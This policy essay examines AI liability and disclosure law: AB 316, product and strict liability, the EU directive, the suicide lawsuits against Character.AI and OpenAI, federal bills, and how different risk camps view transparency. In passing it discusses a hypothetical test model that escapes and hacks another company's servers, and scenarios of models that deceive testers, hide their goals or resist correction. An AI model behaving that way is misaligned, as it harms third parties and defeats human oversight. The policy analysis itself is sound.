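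AB 316 removes only part of this difficulty, and it does not create strict liability. According to a summary on the website Humanoid Liability, a defendant can still argue that it took ordinary care, that the AI did not cause the injury, that the plaintiff was partly at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable. A developer's argument that it could not have foreseen what its agent would do is close to the argument the law prohibits, that the agent caused the harm autonomously. Judges will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

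### Product liability and strict liability

Product liability law makes sellers legally responsible for defective products. Plaintiffs can claim that the maker produced an item badly, designed it badly or failed to warn about its dangers. A cracked bottle is a production defect, and its maker is liable even if it ran the factory carefully. Users of the same chatbot version normally get the same software, so claims against AI companies mostly concern design and warnings.

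Design claims are not fully strict, because many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Courts weigh the cost of the alternative against the danger, much as they do under the Hand formula. But they judge the product rather than the company's conduct, so the plaintiff doesn't have to find out who at the company made which decisions. California also lets plaintiffs win some cases by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

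Liability without proof of carelessness or a defect is rare. American courts reserve it mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The table shows what each rule would mean for the pharmacy's customer.

| Rule | What she must prove | If the chatbot had no interaction check | If the companies took every reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care caused her injury | She should win | She loses |
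| Product liability for design | A defective design caused her injury | She should win, if the chatbot is a product | She probably loses, but might win under a consumer-expectations test |
| Strict liability without a defect | The chatbot's answer caused her injury | She wins | She wins |

Strict liability would not necessarily make the pharmacy more careful. It would still buy the database, because $200,000 is less than $450,000, and it would still not pay $4 million for pharmacists. But it would also have to pay the remaining $150,000 for the other five injuries, which it could ignore under negligence. Because of that cost, it might limit the chatbot to simpler questions or close it down.

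### The European rules

The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. The new version, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it is installed or used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of private data. The directive does not cover discrimination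 or purely financial losses.

Its evidence rules address the difficulty of seeing inside an AI system. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Courts must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that type of harm
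- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. A claimant who would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link only has to show that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The pharmacy's customer would be better off in Europe, but the companies could still argue that their software worked and only the advice was wrong. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, which is meant to exclude the content of things like e-books. She would reply that the software's purpose is to give safe answers. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude this defence in certain circumstances.

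Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the Commission can take the state to court. A victim's rights may therefore depend for a time on the country where she sues.

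The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People who worry about existing harms lost more from the withdrawal than people who worry about catastrophes. For example, a job applicant rejected by biased software has no injury that the Product Liability Directive covers, so she must rely on national rules on fault and discrimination.

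### The cases against Character Technologies and OpenAI

The best-known American cases concern suicides. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the platform's owner, Character Technologies, and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) calls the lawsuit potentially pathbreaking.

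Lawyers disagree about what the judge decided. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), she found the chatbot to be a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design. Mondaq's article on generative AI companies states that the question remained open. The two readings differ less than they seem to. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia complained about defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. But she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she made no final judgment on the facts.

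The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as free speech. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

The parties in Garcia's case settled, so no higher court will review those rulings. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that Character.AI and Google settled both her suit and one over the death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, without disclosing terms or admitting liability. *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), published at about the same time, counts only one settlement by Character.AI.

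The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed information about suicide and that the company knew of such dangers but failed to warn them. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company denies ChatGPT caused the death. OpenAI says that Raine had suicidal thoughts years before he used the product, that he misused it, and that he broke terms of service which prohibit asking for advice on self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

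A San Francisco court is now handling *Raine* together with eleven other cases so that one judge can manage their shared questions. *Raine* does not appear to have reached a verdict. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agrees, the product liability claims could fail while the negligence claims continue. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company is using a similar argument in Florida, where it asked a federal court in October to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT can't be a product and that chatbots are not liable when a criminal uses factual information.

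A verdict against two social media companies has encouraged the plaintiffs. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman whose mental health had suffered from her childhood use of Instagram and YouTube. The companies relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The judge upheld the verdict in June and, as Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains, distinguished the content on a platform from the platform's design. An appeals court may disagree, and the distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose design produces its content.

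On October 14, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The attorneys general allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when its design seriously endangered children and other vulnerable users. Claims about misleading marketing may succeed even if ChatGPT is not legally a product. On October 16, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

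### Three federal bills

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Hawley argued in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car, so they should be able to sue the maker of a chatbot.

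National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty (a specific promise about the product) and strict liability. The bill is less strict than this list suggests. For a design claim, the text on congress.wiki requires the claimant to prove that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care, which is the language of negligence, and that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. The bill makes an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that it does not define this phrase.

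The bill would help plaintiffs a good deal in other respects. They could use circumstantial evidence to support an inference of a defect, much as the malfunction doctrine allows. Developers could not argue that a danger was obvious to a user under 18. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before Congress passed it, if the suit began afterwards. National Law Review calls this retroactivity the bill's most notable shortcoming.

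The AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals only with hacking, would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, to AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced it around the start of October 2026 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to MeriTalk, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage.

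Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A case against a developer seems easier to prove than one against an operator, because "had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" both resemble negligence standards. But the penalties are heavier than in an ordinary civil case. Murphy said the bill would make company heads develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

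Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft concerns harm caused by developers' agents, and Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Its effect depends largely on whether a developer could defend itself by proving reasonable care. Without that defense, the act would be a form of strict liability and go well beyond the Hawley–Murphy bill. If the defense were available, the act would mainly make clear that people may sue a developer they have no contract with.

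| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Introduced September 2025 | Introduced autumn 2026 | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Harm | Harm from AI systems generally | Hacking by AI agents | Harm from AI agents |
| Who pays | Developers; deployers who modify or misuse a system | Developers and operators | Developers |
| Standard | Reasonable care for design; strict liability for some defects | Reasonable safeguards for developers; recklessness for operators | Open to revision while a draft |
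| Who may sue | Individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General | State attorneys general and the US Attorney General | Injured people, including third parties |

The existing hacking law already lets some victims sue for their losses, so private claims may also be possible under the Hawley–Murphy bill.

The bills would treat the earlier example of the escaped model differently. A developer was testing an unreleased model on computer security tasks when it broke into another company's servers. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, the developer could hardly deny knowing that the model might be able to hack, since it was testing that ability. The main question would be whether its closed network was a reasonable safeguard. The AI LEAD Act is a poor fit because nobody had sold or deployed the model. The CLAIM Act is meant to help third parties like the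 company whose servers the model entered.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

A deployer can make a safe model dangerous. The pharmacy would deserve much of the blame if it instructed the chatbot to give short answers and leave out warnings. If the model invented a reassuring answer despite sensible instructions, the developer might be more responsible. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds data providers and users to the list of parties, and notes that a system can change after release. An accident may therefore have several causes, in different companies and at different times.

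Many legal systems handle this with joint and several liability. Suppose the customer wins $100,000 and the court finds the developer 70% responsible and the pharmacy 30%. She may collect the full amount from either company, which can then recover the other's share. This protects her if one company is bankrupt or abroad. Some American states instead limit each defendant's liability to its own share. The EU directive adopts joint and several liability, and so does a Senate draft described in Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

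The AI LEAD Act would place liability primarily on the developer. A deployer would be liable if it made substantial changes without permission or intentionally misused the system. Otherwise it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case, provided that the developer was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction. This would benefit the pharmacy, which can't inspect the model. But failing to test a chatbot is neither a change nor intentional misuse, so the customer might have to rely on negligence law to hold a deployer liable for that failure.

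Pearson (2026) would go further and shield end users from negligence claims, arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable for them to judge. This shield is reasonable for a person who follows a chatbot's advice at home. But a business that uses AI to serve thousands of people is better able to test it, and a shield would give the business less reason to do so.

Contracts can shift the cost again. A developer may cap what it owes a business customer, or require the customer to indemnify it, which means covering the developer's losses from lawsuits. If the pharmacy paid the injured woman $100,000 and its contract capped the developer's contribution at $20,000, the pharmacy would bear $80,000 even if the model was the main cause of the injury. The contract doesn't reduce the woman's claim, because she didn't sign it.

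Companies also use their terms of service as a defense against users. In *Raine*, OpenAI cited a term in which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. Whether courts enforce such terms depends on the claim and the state, and they are often unwilling to do so in cases of physical injury. The AI LEAD Act would make terms unenforceable if they waive users' rights or unreasonably restrict liability. The EU directive bars companies from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

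### How disclosure affects lawsuits, and lawsuits affect disclosure

Information that a transparency law requires developers to disclose can help a plaintiff with most parts of her case. A published risk assessment may show that the developer foresaw the danger. If a developer reports that its new model can break into computer networks, it can't later claim under the Hawley–Murphy bill that it had no reason to know of that capability. A safety framework may contain a promise that the company later broke. Courts generally accept a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of negligence, though not as conclusive proof.

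Courts can also learn from published frameworks what other developers do. If four large companies test their models for a certain danger and a fifth does not, the fifth will have trouble arguing that its conduct was reasonable. But following common practice does not prove that a developer acted reasonably, because a whole industry can be careless. Judge Learned Hand made this point in a 1932 case about tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court held their owners liable even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

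The state frontier laws would give the pharmacy's customer little of this evidence, because they cover only catastrophic risks and keep incident reports confidential. A plaintiff can still ask a court to order a company to hand over internal records, but she first needs to know enough to bring a case.

Lawsuits can also reveal information. The EU directive gives defendants a strong reason to disclose evidence, because a court will presume a defect if they refuse. Some of the information stays private, such as the logs of Adam Raine's conversations, which are sealed.

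Fear of lawsuits can also make companies less open. An engineer who writes that a model "sometimes gives dangerous medical advice" may help her colleagues fix it, but a plaintiff's lawyer may later read the note to a jury. To avoid this, a company may write less down, run fewer tests or word its public reports too vaguely to commit it to anything. National Law Review instead recommends that companies record their tests, the designs they rejected and their reasons, because such records may be critical in defending against a negligence claim. This advice suits a company whose records show care better than one that found a problem and released the model anyway.

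Lawmakers have dealt with this conflict in other fields. American courts generally don't allow a plaintiff to use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because allowing it might discourage repairs. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that the board can investigate crashes without deciding who pays. Victims can still use the evidence behind a report, such as the wreckage or the maintenance records. A similar rule for AI incidents could keep the report a developer sends to the state out of lawsuits while still letting victims prove the facts with other evidence. A safe harbour, which shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, would protect developers more but reduce what victims can recover.

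A federal transparency law does not have to limit lawsuits. Under GAAIA, a proposed federal AI framework, people would keep their common law remedies, including product liability claims, according to an explanation from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (June 2026). Developers would have to publish information that plaintiffs could use against them.

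## Why people with opposed forecasts support both measures

Disclosure and liability rules have supporters among people who worry about present harms, people who expect AI to change society gradually, and people who fear catastrophe. These supporters have different reasons and would write each rule differently.

### The case from present harms

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

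In a joint reply published by DAIR (2023), the paper's authors named three harms that they thought the letter had ignored: companies were exploiting workers and stealing data to build their products, synthetic media was reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They wanted "regulation that enforces transparency", which would require companies to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media and to disclose their training data and model architectures (the design of the networks they train).

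A company can hide much of this harm because only its staff know how it built the product. For example, a researcher who suspects that a hiring program favours men would want to know whether its training data came from firms that mostly hired men. But training data would not reveal every harm the authors raised. They also mentioned workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of AI systems, and the public would learn about those workers only if companies also had to disclose working conditions.

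The authors argue that describing a chatbot as a mind that decides things makes the company that designed it seem less to blame for what it does. They wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", and that companies that build and deploy generative systems should be responsible for making them safe. California's ban on the defence that an AI acted on its own follows the same principle.

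They did not mention lawsuits, and a regulator could also hold a builder accountable by fining it. But under liability, the money goes to the person who was hurt instead of the state. Victims can also sue when a regulator has other priorities, which matters to people who think governments have neglected them.

Liability works best when there is an identifiable victim, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual video. It does much less about concentrated power, which may leave millions of people slightly worse off without giving any of them a legal claim. One proposed political remedy is to give artists, gig workers, immigrants and others whom AI affects most a say in the rules.

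Outsiders can also discover harms by testing products themselves. Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and Shayne Longpre argue that AI companies deter independent researchers from exposing flaws, according to a summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond*. They want Congress to legally protect researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

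### The case from gradual change

Kapoor also wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan. They think lawmakers face a dilemma, because a defence against one kind of AI risk can make another kind worse. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI develops as electricity did, the restriction would weaken competition and leave thousands of products dependent on one model, so a single flaw could affect all of them.

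In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, though many people would try to settle the question that way. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because so many have happened, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. For AI catastrophe there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

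Narayanan and Kapoor think people can learn more about the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its makers' intentions. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. Likewise, they argue, the true risk of misalignment may be zero, and research could help establish whether it is. They therefore treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and disclosure as one way to get the evidence.

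They mostly want measurements of AI in use. They complain that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, depends on news stories, so it misses harms that journalists overlook or find uninteresting. A legal duty to report incidents would fill some of this gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare cars with social media. When a car's brakes fail, people can usually trace the crash to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute how far social media has harmed its users, and market pressure on those companies has been weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to start collecting evidence early.

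Disclosure also supports resilience, the approach they prefer to restrictions on who may have powerful AI. A resilient society can absorb a shock and limit the damage. For example, email filters and staff training can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. A bank can prepare for a new kind of attack only if it knows the attack has become possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people are bad at predicting AI's social effects. In their view, the AI election manipulation that many observers expected had not happened. Most people did not foresee AI companions or the harm done by flattering chatbots.

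Narayanan and Kapoor say much less about liability. They borrow the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens's classification of four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. They write that liability "fares better" than the first two, with the reservations described earlier, but they choose resilience.

Liability comes up again in a passage on how regulation can help a technology spread. They write that it is often unclear how liability law applies to AI, and that small drones had a similar problem until the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly. By this reasoning, a company may benefit from a clear liability rule even if it sometimes has to pay under that rule.

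Narayanan and Kapoor don't say whom they would prefer to hold liable, but other parts of the essay suggest it is the deployer, such as a pharmacy that knows its chatbot answers questions about medicines. They note that a model can be asked to write a persuasive email without any information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster. They also criticise rules that make developers responsible for risks in particular deployments, since the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee them all.

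They returned to the limits of government action in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

- it restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate but have not seen
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order.

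An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. A disclosure law passed in the ordinary way has few of them, since it requires a company to provide information but doesn't stop it from doing anything. Liability lacks the first feature, because a court awards damages only after harm occurs, but it can have the second. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital and the hospital wins a lawsuit against the developer, the developer pays for a crime it did not commit. Kapoor and Narayanan raise this objection against limits on the release of models, but it also applies to some kinds of liability.

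Their argument against aggressive AI safety laws does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, as a reviewer points out for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work.

### The case from fear of catastrophe

People who fear catastrophe want outsiders to get a warning before a dangerous capability reaches the world. In October 2024, Kokotajlo and Ball jointly proposed a way to provide that warning without first settling how dangerous AI is. They noted that forecasts for the next decade ranged from an invention about as important as word processing to AI that is generally more capable than humans. The evidence that might narrow this range was inside a few companies that rarely published their most advanced research. Kokotajlo and Ball argued that without this evidence, the public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it needed to.

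Under the first measure, a company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in a model, as defined in the company's own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. If a model in testing learned to find unknown flaws in hospital software, a public notice would give hospitals time to strengthen their defences before criminals had similar tools. But because each company's plan defines which capabilities count, a company with a vague plan might never have anything to announce.

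Their second measure was for companies to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They gave three reasons. Users could tell whether a model's odd behaviour was intended, and researchers could collect the cases where it wasn't. Outsiders could spot mistakes in the published document, much as programmers find bugs in open-source code. And if AI systems become part of government and the economy, citizens have a democratic right to know what principles guide those systems.

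The third measure was to publish safety cases, the companies' reasons for believing that their models won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact sensitive details. No regulator would have to approve a safety case, so scientists could criticise a weak one but not block a release. For whistleblowers, Ball and Kokotajlo wanted to start from the final text of SB 1047. They thought all four measures could work either as law or as voluntary commitments.

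*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Brass and co-authors, proposes that developers report safety-critical information to industry and civil society as well as to government. The paper argues that this would help developers make better decisions about their own risks and help lawmakers write more precise rules.

A second reason for disclosure is that secrecy may be dangerous, as Kokotajlo argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects a company to build AI that can do its researchers' jobs, then use it to build better systems before telling anyone. Its leaders would keep quiet for fear of public anger, faster competition and a government order to stop. He guessed at the time that companies already announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed.

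In Kokotajlo's scenario, only a few dozen people could check whether the new systems were trustworthy. They would be in a hurry and have reasons to believe that everything was fine. Many flaws would be harmless, because someone would notice and fix them. But a capable system with the wrong goals might hide this and resist correction, and Kokotajlo thinks one such failure could cause a catastrophe. Even if the systems did exactly what their makers wanted, a tiny group would have extraordinary power over everyone else.

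Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought announcing progress would make rivals go faster. He changed his mind when he concluded that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He now wants companies to keep their model weights secret but publish their best internal test results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models the companies use internally. He concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and says he is more confident in his account of the problem than in any particular policy.

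OpenAI writes in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that it sees early signs of AI speeding up AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to require developers to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research. It also asks for laws on incident reporting, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal included the last two.

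The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, has since developed a more radical plan as part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* proposes total research transparency, which would let the public see almost all of a frontier developer's algorithms, code and experiments immediately. Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second would help stop anyone from smuggling out the weights. The plan's supporters think companies would have less reason to take risks for a technical advantage if they had to share every discovery immediately. They also expect better regulation, because officials would no longer depend on advice from employees of the companies they regulate.

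*Total research transparency would be nice* gives an outside evaluator's view. It objects that evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, currently have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

The third reason concerns liability. A developer that takes a risk with a new model collects the profit if things go well, while strangers suffer much of the damage if they don't. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn a company an extra $40 million but add a 1 in 200 chance of a cyberattack that costs other people $20 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, so society would do better if the company waited. The company would gain by releasing early, but having to pay for the attack would give it a reason to wait.

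In its recommendations on the US Senate's AI roadmap, the Future of Life Institute asked for strict liability and used the legal term "abnormally dangerous activity", which would put AI development in the same category as blasting. Strict liability appeals to this camp because a victim would not have to prove what reasonable care means for a technology its makers can't fully predict. The law professor Gabriel Weil also favours strict liability, and proposes extra damages to account for disasters too large to compensate.

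This camp supports liability less widely than disclosure. Ball and Kokotajlo left it out, and Marsh does not make it a priority in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post that most of the AI Futures Project's staff tentatively agree with. Marsh wants the federal government to understand AI much better, partly through a congressional committee that can summon company leaders. He also wants the United States to prepare for a deal with China, starting with mutual transparency about AI progress. The AI Futures Project does give courts a role in its later plan, arguing that judges can oversee AI development more effectively when more of the evidence is public.

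### Why a policy can be sound under many forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Some simple algebra shows how this lets people agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability of disaster. Let p be the probability that AI is as dangerous as Kokotajlo fears. Let D be the value of a policy if it is that dangerous, and N the policy's value if it is not. The expected value of the policy is

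p × D + (1 − p) × N

Suppose a licensing rule for frontier models is worth 100 if the danger is real, because it might prevent a disaster, and −10 if it isn't, because it reduces competition. The rule is worth having only if p, the probability that the danger is real, is above about 9%, so people have to argue about p. Now suppose a disclosure rule is worth 20 if the danger is real and 1 if it isn't. Both numbers are positive, so the rule is worth having whatever p is. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put a number on p, but they can still accept the disclosure rule.

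The argument shows only that disclosure is better than nothing. With these invented figures, anyone who puts p above about 12% would choose the licence over disclosure if only one were possible. Someone who thinks disaster is likely may therefore support a transparency bill but still consider it a minor achievement.

The argument also depends on the empirical claim that N is positive. A disclosure rule that cost companies a great deal and produced documents nobody read would fail that test. *Radical Optionality*, a set of recommendations for governments that take advanced AI seriously, includes reporting and transparency rules among steps that need not create significant barriers to innovation. But a report that a large developer can easily write may be a significant expense for a small one.

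The think tank CFG tried to apply this kind of test systematically in *AI Preparedness*. Evaluators considered how more than forty policy options for Europe would perform in five futures: a plateau in AI progress, AI systems that automate their own improvement, dominance by a few companies, an arms race between the United States and China, and international cooperation. CFG kept twenty options, including promoting the EU's Code of Practice, with its commitments on safety frameworks, as a global baseline. None of the twenty was a liability rule, but this is weak evidence against liability because CFG was looking for ways to strengthen Europe's position and says its list is not exhaustive.

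Few policies pass such a test easily. Marsh discusses several that could help in one future and do damage in another. Secure data centres, for example, would make it harder to steal a model but also harder for outsiders to see what a company was doing. He is also unsure about export controls on AI chips, which might strengthen the American position but make a deal with China less likely.

Legislators can also support strict liability without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is or writing an estimate into the law, because the rule requires payment only if harm occurs. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible should expect developers to pay almost nothing for catastrophes, while someone who thinks it likely should expect the rule to change what developers do.

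Negligence has less of this advantage, because the Hand formula depends on how likely the disaster was. Strict liability avoids that question, but it is the version of liability most likely to discourage development, which was one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reservations. Its effect also depends on the developer's own forecast, since a company whose managers think disaster is impossible will not spend much to prevent it.

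### Whether the measures show who is right

Supporters also hope that disclosure will narrow the camps' disagreement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for a "robust and transparent evidence environment", beginning with requirements that companies publish information about their systems. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, by the developer Anthropic, argues that views on catastrophic risk differ and that transparency could show lawmakers whether they need further regulation. Anthropic has an interest in putting transparency first, since stricter rules would then have to wait for the evidence.

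Information about automated research would be especially useful. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies publish data on how much of their research AI is doing, so that outside experts can model the trend. Kokotajlo's scenario would look more plausible if AI were doing more of the work and each new model arrived sooner than the last, and less plausible if AI did most of the work and progress did not accelerate.

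Such data might not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, however. They don't expect self-improving AI to become a superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology. Faster progress inside laboratories is compatible with that view. Testing it would require data on how quickly hospitals, banks and governments give AI important work, which frontier transparency laws don't cover.

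People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same report. Suppose a developer discloses that its model deceived testers and that engineers then fixed the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, so they could take this as a sign that ordinary safety work succeeds. Kokotajlo could reply that the engineers found only the deception the model failed to hide. Disclosure is more likely to settle narrower questions, such as whether attackers have used a particular model against hospitals.

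Lawsuits produce evidence too, but many settle on secret terms, and courts learn only about harm that has already happened. Ten years without a major lawsuit would reassure someone who expects AI's dangers to grow slowly much more than it would reassure someone who expects a sudden disaster after years of apparent safety.

### How each camp would design the rules

A member of the present-harms camp would ask whose medical writing the developer used to train the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot, and whether the model gives worse advice to some groups of patients. Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know how often such chatbots injure people. Kokotajlo would be more interested in whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and in what the developer's next, unreleased model can do.

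The table gives the version of each rule that best fits each camp's arguments. The first two camps' entries on timing and the second camp's entry on who pays are inferences from those arguments.

| | Present harms | Gradual change | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to disclose | Training data, model architecture, use of synthetic media | How people use AI, and how it fails | Dangerous capabilities, training goals, safety cases |
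| When | When a product reaches the public | Throughout its use | As soon as the company observes a capability, even before release |
| Who discloses | Companies that build generative AI | Developers of high-stakes systems, and deployers | The few companies at the frontier |
| Who pays for harm | Builders, for what their products do | Often the deployer, who knows the context | Developers, even if they were careful |

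Disclosure rules can mostly be combined. A company can publish both a summary of its training data and a report on dangerous capabilities, and California requires both through separate laws. Tran (2025) writes in *The Age of AI Anxiety* that both sceptics of catastrophe and people who fear it had wanted the transparency and whistleblower rules in SB 53, though SB 53 does not cover training data.

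The camps' demands conflict in a few places. DAIR asked companies to disclose model architectures, while Ball and Kokotajlo asked them to disclose only that a model had a new capability, so that companies could keep their methods private. The AI Futures Project's later plan would make nearly all algorithms public. Its supporters guess that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, and they accept this leakage only as part of an international agreement. Even that plan would keep much of the training data inside guarded data centres, although training data was one of the first things DAIR wanted to see.

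People also disagree about whether rules should apply to models or to their uses. Supporters of rules on models say such rules put the work of compliance on developers and leave everyone else free to use AI as they like. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds serious problems with both approaches. Rules on uses can be just as burdensome, and they affect developers indirectly, because customers who face high compliance costs may decide not to use AI.

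Liability rules are harder to combine, because the law has to decide who pays. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can run and change it, and a criminal removes the safeguards and uses it for fraud. Under strict liability for developers, the developer would pay for conduct it could not monitor, and many developers would stop publishing weights. Someone who fears catastrophe might welcome this, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Narayanan and Kapoor would count it as a loss, because they want defenders to have powerful tools and smaller companies to be able to compete. N would be negative for them in the formula above, and the two camps would again be arguing about p.

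## Why opponents of new regulation back both, and what they ask in return

Opponents of new AI regulation can accept disclosure and liability because neither requires a company to get permission before it releases a product. But they usually have in mind ordinary negligence law and simple publication duties, and they resist strict liability and compulsory audits. Some also ask for protection from lawsuits for companies that disclose enough.

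### The free-market case for courts and disclosure

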